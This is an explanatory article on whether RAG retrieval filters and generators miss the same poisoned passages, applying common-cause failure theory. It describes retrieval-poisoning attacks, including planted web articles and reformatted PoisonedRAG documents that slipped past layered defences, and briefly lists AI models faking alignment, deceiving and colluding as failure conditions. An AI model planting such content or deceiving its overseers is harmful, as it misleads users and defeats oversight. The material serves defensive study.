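# Do retrieval filters and the generators behind them fail together?

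## What a retrieval filter does and why it is counted as a second layer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. A language model alone has only what it absorbed in training, but the search lets it answer from a company's private files or this morning's news and name the page an answer came from. The search returns whatever text looks close to the question, whether or not it is true. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can add even a few documents to an open collection controls a good part of what the model reads and, through that, what it says.

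Many RAG systems put a retrieval filter between the search and the generator, the model that reads the retrieved passages and writes the answer. The filter selects which passages the generator may read. Engineers often count it as a second layer of protection, on top of whatever resistance the generator has by itself. How much protection it adds depends on whether the filter and the generator fail on different passages. They may fail on the same ones, because the filter is often a small model trained to imitate a large one.

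### One question on its way to an answer

Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted an article on a personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The article cited a made-up contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

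*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route to an answer into six stages. Suppose someone asks a RAG system which tech journalist is best at eating hot dogs. Germain's false article starts as an external source, one web page among many. At ingestion, the system cuts the page into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. At retrieval, it looks for the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's and may re-sort the results. It then assembles the context by pasting the chosen passages into the prompt beside the question. The generator writes an answer from that prompt. The last stage covers delivering the answer and dealing with the consequences if something has gone wrong. A retrieval filter works between the search and the generator, so if it drops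 Germain's page, the generator never sees it.

The search could find little else on this question. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. Germain guesses that the original page had by then gained support from a few blog posts and from a BBC story that repeated the claims while calling them untrue.

A generator can also stop a bad page on its own. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the hot-dog article did not fool Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. So it is fair to call the generator a layer, though an unreliable one.

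*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a larger field test, gives some idea of how unreliable whole systems are. Researchers invented ten harmless topics, published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, and put three questions per topic to ten AI-search platforms every day for a week. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted article and 28.8% repeated a telltale detail from one. The conditions favoured the planted articles, because the three sites had done best in an earlier round and each topic centred on a fictitious entity, so honest pages contained little to contradict them.

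### Four things a filter can judge

The term "filter" covers components that work quite differently. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates re-ranking defences, which push suspicious documents down the list until they fall below the cut-off, from filters proper, which flag or remove documents before generation. Both can have the same effect on the generator, since it does not receive documents below the cut-off. The property a component checks matters more than whether it re-ranks documents or filters them.

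The oldest criterion is relevance, meaning whether the passage concerns the topic of the question. Search engines have always tried to measure this, but it offers no protection against someone who writes a document to match the question. In the PoisonedRAG attack, each planted document combines the false claim that the attacker wants repeated with a trigger that makes the document look relevant. In the simplest version, the trigger is the target question, copied word for word. A relevance filter will tend to rank such a document high.

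Usefulness, which the technical literature calls utility, asks for more. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage $d$ for a model $L$ on a question $q$ as

$$u(d; L, q) = \mathrm{Acc}(L(q,d)) - \mathrm{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing)),$$

the model's accuracy when it has the passage minus its accuracy when it has none. By this measure a false page has no value, and it has negative value if it talks the model out of a correct answer. But the formula needs the right answer, and a filter at work does not have it. In practice the filter has to estimate usefulness, often with the help of a guess at the answer, and a false page that answers the question squarely can look very useful.

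Some filters instead look for signs that a passage was planted, such as unnatural wording, suspicious clustering with other passages, or a lack of support from the rest of the retrieved material. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes one that sits between search and generation and needs no training and no extra calls to a generating model. Xu and colleagues find that many of these designs assume planted text is abnormal or at least separable from the rest. Attackers undermine that assumption when they use a language model to write fluent, fitting passages. Mohanty and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG's test of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. As a detector, perplexity scored 0.25 on one dataset and 0.12 on another, where 0.5 is chance, so the planted passages looked more natural than the genuine ones.

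Finally, a filter may screen for harmful content such as abuse or dangerous instructions, which is separate from screening for falsehood. Even a perfect screen of this kind would not prevent all unsafe output. Xu and colleagues describe work showing that retrieved context can lead a model to unsafe output even when the model and the documents are each safe on their own.

Germain's page would probably pass three of these four tests, because it is on topic, names a winner, and is harmless to read. Only a search for signs of planting might catch it, and there were few signs to find, since the page was an ordinary, well-formed web article whose only defect was that it was false. A good score for selecting relevant or useful passages is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop a planted one.

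### A small filter trained on a large model's judgments

Large language models can judge whether passages are useful, but running one over a long list of them takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the usual limit at 10 to 20 passages per question. That is too few when the search ranks the useful passages low, or when a question needs many of them. They address this with distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher).

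The teacher was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues took 100,000 search queries from MS MARCO, a public collection, and fetched 20 candidate passages for each. They instructed the teacher to answer the question first, from the passages or from its own knowledge, and then list the passages that were both relevant and useful for producing a correct answer. The student, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for three rounds on those outputs, so it learned to draft a provisional answer as well as select passages.

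In use, the student works down a list of 100 candidate passages in windows of 20. It drafts an answer, picks passages, carries up to ten of them into the next window alongside new candidates, and drafts again.

Distillation worked fairly well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's selections with the passages marked as evidence in the dataset. On a combined measure of completeness and precision, the small model scored 44.9 out of 100 before distillation and 57.0 after it, while the teacher scored 70.3. A separate generator gave exactly the right answer 33.1% of the time with the small model's selections before distillation, 39.0% with its selections afterward, and 42.6% with the teacher's. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap in selection and somewhat more than half the gap in answers. On the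 same hardware, the small model took about half as long to run as the teacher.

Two details of this design bear on shared failure. First, the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's output, right or wrong, so if some kind of misleading passage tended to fool the teacher, the student's training data would include examples of that error. Second, the filter drafts a provisional answer partly from the passages it has to judge. Zhang and colleagues explain that they start from the top of the list because poor passages can spoil the draft, and with it the judgment of every passage in the window. If Germain's article were near the top, the draft might well name Germain as champion, and the article would then look like excellent evidence. This last step is an inference from the design, because the experiments used ordinary collections with no planted documents.

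### Four kinds of kinship between filter and generator

Qwen3-32B, the selector's teacher, labelled the training data and served as a point of comparison for selection. The generators were Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the teacher's family. The selector was therefore not distilled from the generator in any of the experiments. It would be only if an operator deployed the teacher as the generator.

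The same few models are enough to illustrate all the possibilities.

| Kinship | Filter | Generator | Did Zhang and colleagues test this pairing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | No |
| Student of the generator | 1.7B student of Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | No |
| Same family | 1.7B student of Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes |
| Unrelated | 1.7B student of Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes |

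Using one model as both filter and generator is convenient because the operator has only one system to run. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on AI applications, advises against letting a model guard itself, partly because of jailbreaks and injected prompts. On ordinary answer quality, Zhang and colleagues found in an October 2025 study of four models that every model did better with passages selected by a stronger model than with its own selections. This does not show that a model repeats its own mistakes as a filter, because the stronger model may simply be better at selecting passages.

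The same study used correct answers to identify the passages that helped each model, and found that every model did best with its own set and worse with the sets made for others. Designers who care about answer quality therefore have a reason to fit the filter to the generator, and some train filters on the generator's own successes. Accuracy scores cannot show whether this fitting also makes the two fail together.

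Models of the same family come from one developer and are likely to share training data and methods. "Unrelated" means that the components come from different developers, or that the filter involves no trained model at all. The word describes only where components come from, so unrelated components may still read the same text. Mohanty and colleagues had three models from three vendors answer from one shared set of passages. When that set was uniformly poisoned, the models' agreement reached 0.96 on a scale where 1 is unanimity, and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. None of the models had been taught by another, but all three had read the same false evidence.

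### Misses, joint failures and the multiplication argument

A retrieval filter fails when it lets a bad passage through, where "bad" may mean false, planted or harmful. A generator fails when it gives a false or harmful answer after being shown that passage. In a joint failure, both fail on the same passage and the false or harmful answer reaches the user.

Whether the generator misses on a passage depends on what it would do if shown that passage, even if the filter blocks it. The finished system never shows the generator blocked passages, so to learn whether the misses overlap, a tester has to switch the filter off and run the generator on everything. Miss rates also don't count the good passages a filter throws away, so a useless filter that blocks every passage would have a miss rate of zero.

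The case for stacking the two comes from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a system stays safe when some fail. Safety engineers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and works through an example in which independent protections reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that, if the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the miss rate of layer $i$.

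Without a filter, a generator that received 100 bad passages might give bad answers on 30 of them. Suppose a filter lets only 20 of the passages through. If the filter and the generator fail independently, the generator would still go wrong on 30% of those 20, so 6 bad answers would reach users instead of 30.

Designers of RAG defences reason in much this way. *RAGuard* (2026) trains its search component to rank poisoned documents low, then adds a "fail-safe" filter that redrafts the answer with each document left out in turn and removes documents whose influence looks abnormal. Mohanty and colleagues built three checks: one on documents as they enter the collection, one that re-ranks search results by trust, and the vote among three vendors' models. They called the checks independent and argued that a planted document would have to get past all of them. Layering appeared to work very well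 against the standard PoisonedRAG attack, cutting attack success from 79% to 1%.

Mohanty and colleagues then changed the formatting of the planted documents, leaving the false text alone. The first check missed all 500 documents they tried, and the later checks did not make up for it. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time on the same question set, compared with 56% with no defence. They attribute this to checks that draw on the same retrieved evidence, and conclude: "Isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence." Few teams have tested their defences this way. Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on RAG defences and name only two as notable examples of evaluation against attackers who know how the defence works. Most of the miss rates that one might multiply together therefore come from tests in which the attacker was not trying to beat the filter.

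The doubt is whether the two layers fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) says that stacked safeguards must fail on different inputs. If the 20 of the 100 bad passages that get past the filter are all among the 30 that mislead the generator, 20 bad answers reach users instead of 6, even though each layer's miss rate is unchanged. A cruder filter that let 40 passages through, but whose misses were unrelated to the generator's, would result in only 12 bad answers, so choosing between the two filters by miss rate alone would mean picking the worse one.

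## Common-cause failure analysis of a filter and a generator

Most real pairs of filter and generator probably fall between independent failure and complete overlap. The miss correlation, φ (phi), measures where a pair falls on that scale. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no results for each bad passage, whether the filter missed it and whether the generator did. φ is 0 when the misses are independent, positive when they tend to fall on the same passages, and negative when they tend to fall on different ones.

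Together with the two miss rates, φ fixes the rate of joint failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the following formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which concerns defences against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates. The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second adds the effect of correlation. The formula is exact for yes-or-no events.

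Suppose the filter misses 10% of bad passages and the generator 20%. The square root comes to 0.12, so every 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points to the joint failure rate. Out of 1,000 bad passages, the counts would be:

| φ | Both miss | Only the filter misses | Only the generator misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 32 | 132 | 768 |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

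In the bottom row the generator stops nothing that the filter lets through, so users are no safer than they would be with the filter and a completely gullible generator. Yet φ is only 0.67. It would reach 1 only if the two layers missed on exactly the same passages, which cannot happen when one misses twice as many as the other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of the checks that AI agents' actions pass through before they run, gives the ceiling for $p_1 \le p_2$ as

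$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

The ceiling on φ is only about 0.15 for a filter that misses 1% of bad passages and a generator that misses 30%. A measured φ of 0.15 for that pair would mean that the generator catches none of the bad passages the filter misses, though someone might call so small a value negligible. For this reason, Yang reports both the raw φ and φ as a fraction of its ceiling.

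Correlation also increases joint failure by a larger factor when misses are rare. At a φ of 0.4, the pair in the table fails jointly 3.4 times as often as it would if the two layers missed passages independently. If each layer missed only 1% of bad passages, the same φ would make joint failure about 41 times as frequent as under independence (0.41% instead of 0.01%). The second layer would still stop more than half of the bad passages that got past the first.

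### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers faced this problem in nuclear plants long before anyone combined language models. A reactor may have two emergency pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but the spare is useless if a technician follows the same faulty maintenance procedure on both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe common-cause failures as events in which several components fail from one shared cause, which can undo the benefit of redundancy. They date the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

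The simplest of these models has a single parameter, the beta factor. An analyst divides each component's failure probability $p$ into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the remainder comes from causes that strike one component alone. Two identical components then fail together with a probability of about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p$ at 1% and β at 10%, this comes to 0.108%, almost eleven times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Once shared causes dominate, adding more identical components helps little. A third would shrink the second term to almost nothing but leave the first unchanged, so the probability would only fall from 0.108% to 0.100%.

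For two identical components that rarely fail, β and φ are almost the same number. In this example φ is 0.099.

The beta factor model suits a filter and a generator less well than it suits two pumps. It assumes that components fail equally often and that a shared cause makes all of them fail, whereas a misleading passage may only make each layer more likely to fail. Yang adds that β is a ratio and doesn't tell an operator how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to. But the distinction between causes that affect one layer and causes that affect both still applies, and it gives a way to look for the shared causes.

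### A fault tree for one bad answer

A fault tree starts from an accident and works down to the events that could produce it. Here the accident is that a user receives a false or harmful answer because of a bad passage. The tree has two branches joined by AND: the filter let the passage through, and the generator gave a bad answer after reading it. Each branch splits into causes joined by OR. The filter may have a fault of its own, such as a cut-off that is too loose, and so may the generator, perhaps a tendency to overlook corrections near the end of a long prompt. The analyst also lists the shared cause under both branches.

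Write $F$ for the filter's own fault, $G$ for the generator's and $C$ for the shared cause. The tree then simplifies:

$$(F \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (G \text{ or } C) = C \text{ or } (F \text{ and } G).$$

On the right, $C$ appears alone, so this one event causes the accident in a system designed to fail only when two events occur.

If a shared cause that always defeats both layers is present in 5% of bad passages, and the remaining faults are independent, then at the earlier miss rates of 10% and 20% both layers fail on 5.8% of bad passages. Only 0.8 points of that come from separate faults that happen to coincide, so eliminating those faults would lower the joint failure rate only to 5%.

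An analyst finds candidates for $C$ by looking for coupling factors, which are things two components share that allow one cause to affect both. A distilled retrieval filter and its generator may have at least five coupling factors.

| Coupling factor | How it could make both layers miss | What might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels | The filter learned a mistaken judgment from a teacher that now serves as the generator | Labels from people or from a different model |
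| Base model | Both descend from one pretrained model and misread the same wording | A filter from another developer, or one with no trained model |
| Training data | Both absorbed the same false claim, or neither ever saw the fact that refutes it | A check against a separate reference collection |
| Passage text | Both read the same fluent, well-targeted falsehood | A check on where the document came from |
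| Objective | Training rewarded both for getting an answer out of a passage, so both favour passages that supply one | A filter trained to recognise planted text |

If an operator paired the 1.7-billion-parameter selector built by Zhang and colleagues with its own teacher as the generator, all five common causes could be present. Replacing the generator with Llama-3.1-8B would remove the first and probably most of the second. The other three would remain to some degree, since developers train on overlapping web text, both models read the passage, and both learned to value passages that lead to answers. A list of trusted websites would have less in common with the generator than the selector does, because it never reads the passage. It would have blocked Germain's hot-dog page, along with most other personal websites, whether or not their content was true.

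A shared cause of failure can also be hard to see from the outside. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven different-looking safeguards, including a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier, a statistic that flags odd strings of characters and an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse. Among the trained safeguards, only two shared training data, both small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity. But all seven protected the same model, and the paper argues that an input which pushes that model off its safe behaviour may also make several of its safeguards more likely to err. The retrieved passage plays a similar role in a RAG system, since every component that reads it is exposed to the same persuasion.

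Developers can introduce another coupling factor after building both components. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging several versions of a program makes each one more reliable but may also make them less diverse. A RAG team runs a similar risk if it repairs its filter and generator against the same collection of planted documents. Both would improve on that collection, but both could remain weak against whatever it leaves out.

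### Failures that coincide without a shared defect

Removing every item in the table would still not make the layers independent. In work for NASA on flight-control software, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that versions of a program written by independent teams are not guaranteed to fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make such software safer by having separate teams write several versions from one specification and taking a vote among their outputs, but the expected gain depended on independent failures.

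Their argument turns on input difficulty. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for the task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of them that fail on input $x$. Some inputs defeat almost none of the programs, and others defeat many. Now pick two programs at random, with no communication between their authors. On a particular input $x$ they fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over the inputs that the system will meet:

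$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

$E[\theta]$ is the average failure rate of a single program, so its square is the result of multiplying two programs' average failure rates. The probability that both fail is this square plus the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Independently written programs therefore fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

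They use two coins as a comparison. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, more than the 0.25 expected of independent coins. The probability is higher because the coins are always tossed under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

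Applied to a filter and a generator, the effect can be much larger. Suppose 90% of bad passages are easy to resist and defeat each layer only 2% of the time. The other 10% are hard and defeat each layer half the time. Each layer's average miss rate is 6.8%, and multiplication predicts joint failure on 0.46% of passages. The actual rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0254,$$

or about 2.5%, roughly 5.5 times the prediction. The layers have no defect in common, and on any given passage the result for one is no guide to the result for the other. But someone who doesn't know which passages are hard learns something from seeing the filter miss, namely that the passage is probably a hard one. The chance that the generator will also miss rises from 6.8% to 37%. Nearly 99% of the joint failures come from the hard tenth.

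Two components can fail together far more often than independence would imply, even when each has a low average failure rate. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which all programs handle 99% of demands correctly and differ only on the rest. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, but the actual figure is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

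Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a larger case with majority voting, in which programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

Another weakness of majority voting is that adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely on inputs that defeat more than half of all possible programs, because the majority is usually wrong on those inputs. This affects the majority vote among three vendors' models that Mohanty and colleagues built, but not a filter followed by a generator, where either can stop a bad passage alone.

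A positive φ is therefore difficult to interpret. In the example with easy and hard passages, φ is 0.33 even though the filter and generator share no teacher, base model or training set. A similar φ for a distilled filter and its generator would not show that distillation caused the correlation. A fairer test would compare the pair with an unrelated filter on the same passages, or calculate φ separately for passages of similar difficulty, which would give zero for each group in the example. But real passages have no difficulty labels, and a tester who estimates difficulty from other models' failures may mistake some shared defects for difficulty. Yang tried to separate shared defects from difficulty in a set of AI judges and found that their relative contributions could not be determined from the data.

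The distinction still matters to someone choosing a filter. Retraining the filter with a new teacher can fix an error it inherited from the old one, but won't help with a passage that would mislead almost any reader.

The theorem concerns averages over all the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee note that two specific programs can even fail on entirely separate inputs. Such a pair would be consistent with the theorem. The theorem therefore undermines the assumption that a filter and a generator fail independently, but it does not give the rate at which any particular pair fails together.

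### Layers that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, so that an input which is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines, and gave each method its own difficulty function. For one program from method $A$ and one from method $B$,

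$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for method $A$ are mostly easy for method $B$, and vice versa, the two fail together less often than independent layers would.

Changing the earlier example so that different passages are hard for each layer shows how much joint failure could fall. Suppose 10% of bad passages defeat the filter half the time and the generator 2% of the time, a different 10% do the reverse, and the remaining 80% defeat each layer 2% of the time. Each layer still misses 6.8% on average, as before. Joint failure is now 0.23%, which is half of what multiplying the two miss rates predicts and about one-eleventh of the rate when the same passages were hard for both layers.

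This suggests looking for a filter whose hard cases are easy for the generator. A check on a document's source might be one. It can easily block a fluent lie on an unknown website, which a generator would find hard to reject. It would miss a clumsy forgery on a hijacked page of a trusted site, but that forgery might not fool the generator.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in advance for a real system. They report a positive correlation between methods in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written programs, and a negative one in another experiment that they call rather contrived. They are more confident that a pair of programs from two equally reliable methods should do better on average than a pair from one method, even if its failures are still positively correlated, because methods always differ somewhat.

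The condition of equal reliability matters because a very different method may produce much worse programs, and then the mixed pair can fail more often than two programs from the better method. Conversely, Littlewood and colleagues point out that two individually inferior methods may make a better pair than the two best methods if the inferior ones are different enough from each other. The crude filter that let 40 passages through was an example, since its misses were unrelated to the generator's. An operator therefore needs to consider both accuracy and difference when choosing a pair.

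### Two ways to count effective layers

A correlation of 0.4 means little to someone who has to decide whether a system has enough protection. Yang proposes a count that is easier to read, the number of independent layers that would produce the joint failure rate actually observed. For a stack of $k$ layers with miss rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and joint miss rate $P_{\text{joint}}$,

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}, \qquad g = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}.$$

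The quantity $g$ is the geometric mean of the miss rates. If the layers fail independently, $P_{\text{joint}}$ equals $g^k$ and the formula returns $k$. It returns less than $k$ if the layers fail together more often than independence predicts, and more than $k$ if they fail together less often.

The filter and generator, with miss rates of 10% and 20%, have a $g$ of 0.141. At a φ of 0.4, they fail jointly on 6.8% of bad passages, and $n_{\text{mult}}$ is 1.37. This value should be compared with a minimum of 1.18, not 1, because $n_{\text{mult}}$ is still 1.18 when the generator fails on every bad passage that the filter misses. The minimum is $\ln p_{\min} / \ln g$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest miss rate in the stack, and it equals 1 only if the miss rates are equal. Yang therefore reports the minimum with each count, along with the fraction of the distance from the minimum to full independence,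 which is 0.24 for this pair.

A stack can have a high count and still be unsafe. Dividing by $\ln g$ largely removes the layers' accuracy from the comparison, so two independent layers that each miss half of all bad passages get the full count of 2 even though they let a quarter of those passages through. When a test finds no joint failures, the formula gives no definite count, so Yang reports only a lower bound, which depends on the number of cases in the test.

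The other count, $n_{\text{eff}}$, comes from the statistics of averages and suits panels whose members vote or give scores. If $n$ judges carry equal weight and the average correlation between the errors of any two is $\bar\varphi$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

Averaging the $n$ judges reduces random error by as much as averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges give an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.1, and adding more judges can never raise it above 2.5. Statisticians also use "effective sample size" for Leslie Kish's formula, which adjusts for unequal weights in a survey, so Yang chose a different name for the layer count to avoid confusion.

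The two counts, $n_{\text{mult}}$ and $n_{\text{eff}}$, can differ for the same components. If ten layers face the mixture of easy and hard passages described above, and each misses 6.8% on average, multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of about two in a trillion. The true rate is about one in 10,000, because all ten miss a hard passage with probability one in 1,024. The ten layers have an $n_{\text{mult}}$ of 3.4, while a panel of ten judges with the same pairwise correlation has an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.5. $n_{\text{mult}}$ is more suitable for a filter followed by a generator, where a bad answer requires both to miss, while $n_{\text{eff}}$ is suited to the errors of a voting panel.

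### Comparing failure conditions before there are data

Both counts need test results, which a designer may not have yet. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai tried another approach in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025). They used argument and published evidence to judge whether each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend could fail under each of seven conditions, and put the 49 answers in a table.

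Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from human raters, from another AI, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering directly alters a model's internal activity. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs and trains them on the combined results. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. The conditions include sudden jumps in AI capability, models that pretend to be aligned from early in training, collusion between AI systems, and tasks where checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.

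Dung and Mai marked AI feedback and weak supervision as vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback to five of those six. The exception was collusion, which they thought impossible when all the feedback comes directly from people. Combining these three methods would add little protection under the conditions that matter most. Debate and representation engineering looked like a better combination. Debate was vulnerable to five conditions and representation engineering to two, with only one in common. That was the danger that a model carries the wrong lesson from its alignment training into new situations, and every technique except Scientist AI was vulnerable to it.

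Such a table is useful early on because it takes little effort to make and shows which combinations share an obvious weakness, so a tester can check those first. A designer could make one for RAG, with filters and generators as rows and kinds of bad passage as columns. A filter that judges usefulness and an ordinary generator would both get a mark under "answers the question directly and nothing else in the results contradicts it". A perplexity detector would get a mark under "fluent planted text", and the generator might too.

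The table cannot be used to calculate φ, however. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, but they estimate neither that chance (the difficulty of the input, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms) nor how often the condition arises. Two techniques marked in the same column might each fail there 5% of the time or 95% of the time. If their failures are otherwise independent, both fail in 0.25% of such cases at the first rate and in about 90% at the second.

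The marks also depend on judgment, and some of Dung and Mai's marks do not match their text. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks the technique as free of both. They call rapid or extreme capability growth a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. They describe the analysis as exploratory and open to revision, which seems right.

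### Why the generator must read what the filter blocked

The records of a running system are not enough to calculate φ. Suppose a red team (people hired to attack the system) has planted 1,000 bad passages. The filter blocked 900, and the generator gave bad answers on 68 of the 100 that got through. The filter's miss rate is therefore 10%, and the joint failure rate is 6.8%. But the operator cannot tell from these records how the generator would have handled the 900 blocked passages, so $p_2$ is unknown and the formula cannot be solved for φ.

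Very different systems could produce the same records. If the generator would have missed 132 of the blocked passages, its overall miss rate is 20% and φ is 0.4, as in the middle row of the first table. The operator should then look for a different filter, because one that missed just as often but independently of the generator would cut the bad answers from 68 to 20. If the generator would have missed 612 of the blocked passages, its miss rate is 68% on both the blocked passages and those that got through, and φ is 0. The same replacement would then change nothing, and the operator would need a better generator or a filter that misses less.

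A tester can tell these apart by running the generator on all 1,000 passages with the filter off, and running the filter separately on the same passages. Each passage then has two results, and counting the four possible combinations gives each component's miss rate and φ. The question and the other retrieved passages should stay the same in both runs, because a generator that repeats a false claim when it appears alone may not repeat it when a true claim appears with it.

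The two layers must also receive the same passages, word for word. If an attacker gets one version of a false claim past the filter and fools the generator with another, each layer is vulnerable to that claim, but we don't know whether any single document would defeat both. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an earlier version of their own work had described defences as failing on the same inputs when the attack had produced a separate prompt for each defence. They argue that results from separate prompts don't set a limit on results from shared prompts, or the reverse.

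Even a carefully measured φ describes the filter and generator operating in parallel, but in use the filter runs first and changes what the generator reads. If an attacker plants five copies of a lie and the filter removes four, the generator receives the fifth with a higher proportion of honest passages and may not repeat it. If the filter instead removes the one honest page that contradicted the lie, the generator may repeat a claim it would otherwise have rejected. A tester also has to run the full system to find out how often either happens.

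## Experiments on independently written software

Software engineers tested whether separately built components fail independently long before retrieval filters existed. The best-known test concerned N-version programming, the practice Eckhardt and Lee analysed, in which a system takes a vote among separately written versions of a program. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran every version on every input, so they could count coincident failures directly.

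### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Students wrote the programs in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which came from an aerospace company. Each program had to use radar echoes to check 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

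Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

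Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number of coincident failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one input. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so φ for the pair is 0.59, the highest value that their failure rates allow. Other pairs of faulty programs never failed on the same input.

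A filter followed by a generator is more like a pair of programs that produces an error only when both fail than like a vote. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate how often such pairs would have failed. A single program failed on 702 inputs per million on average, and two programs chosen at random failed together on 13. Multiplying the failure rates predicts 0.4. The second program therefore cut failures by a factor of 54, compared with the factor of about 1,900 predicted by multiplication.

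Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One shared fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

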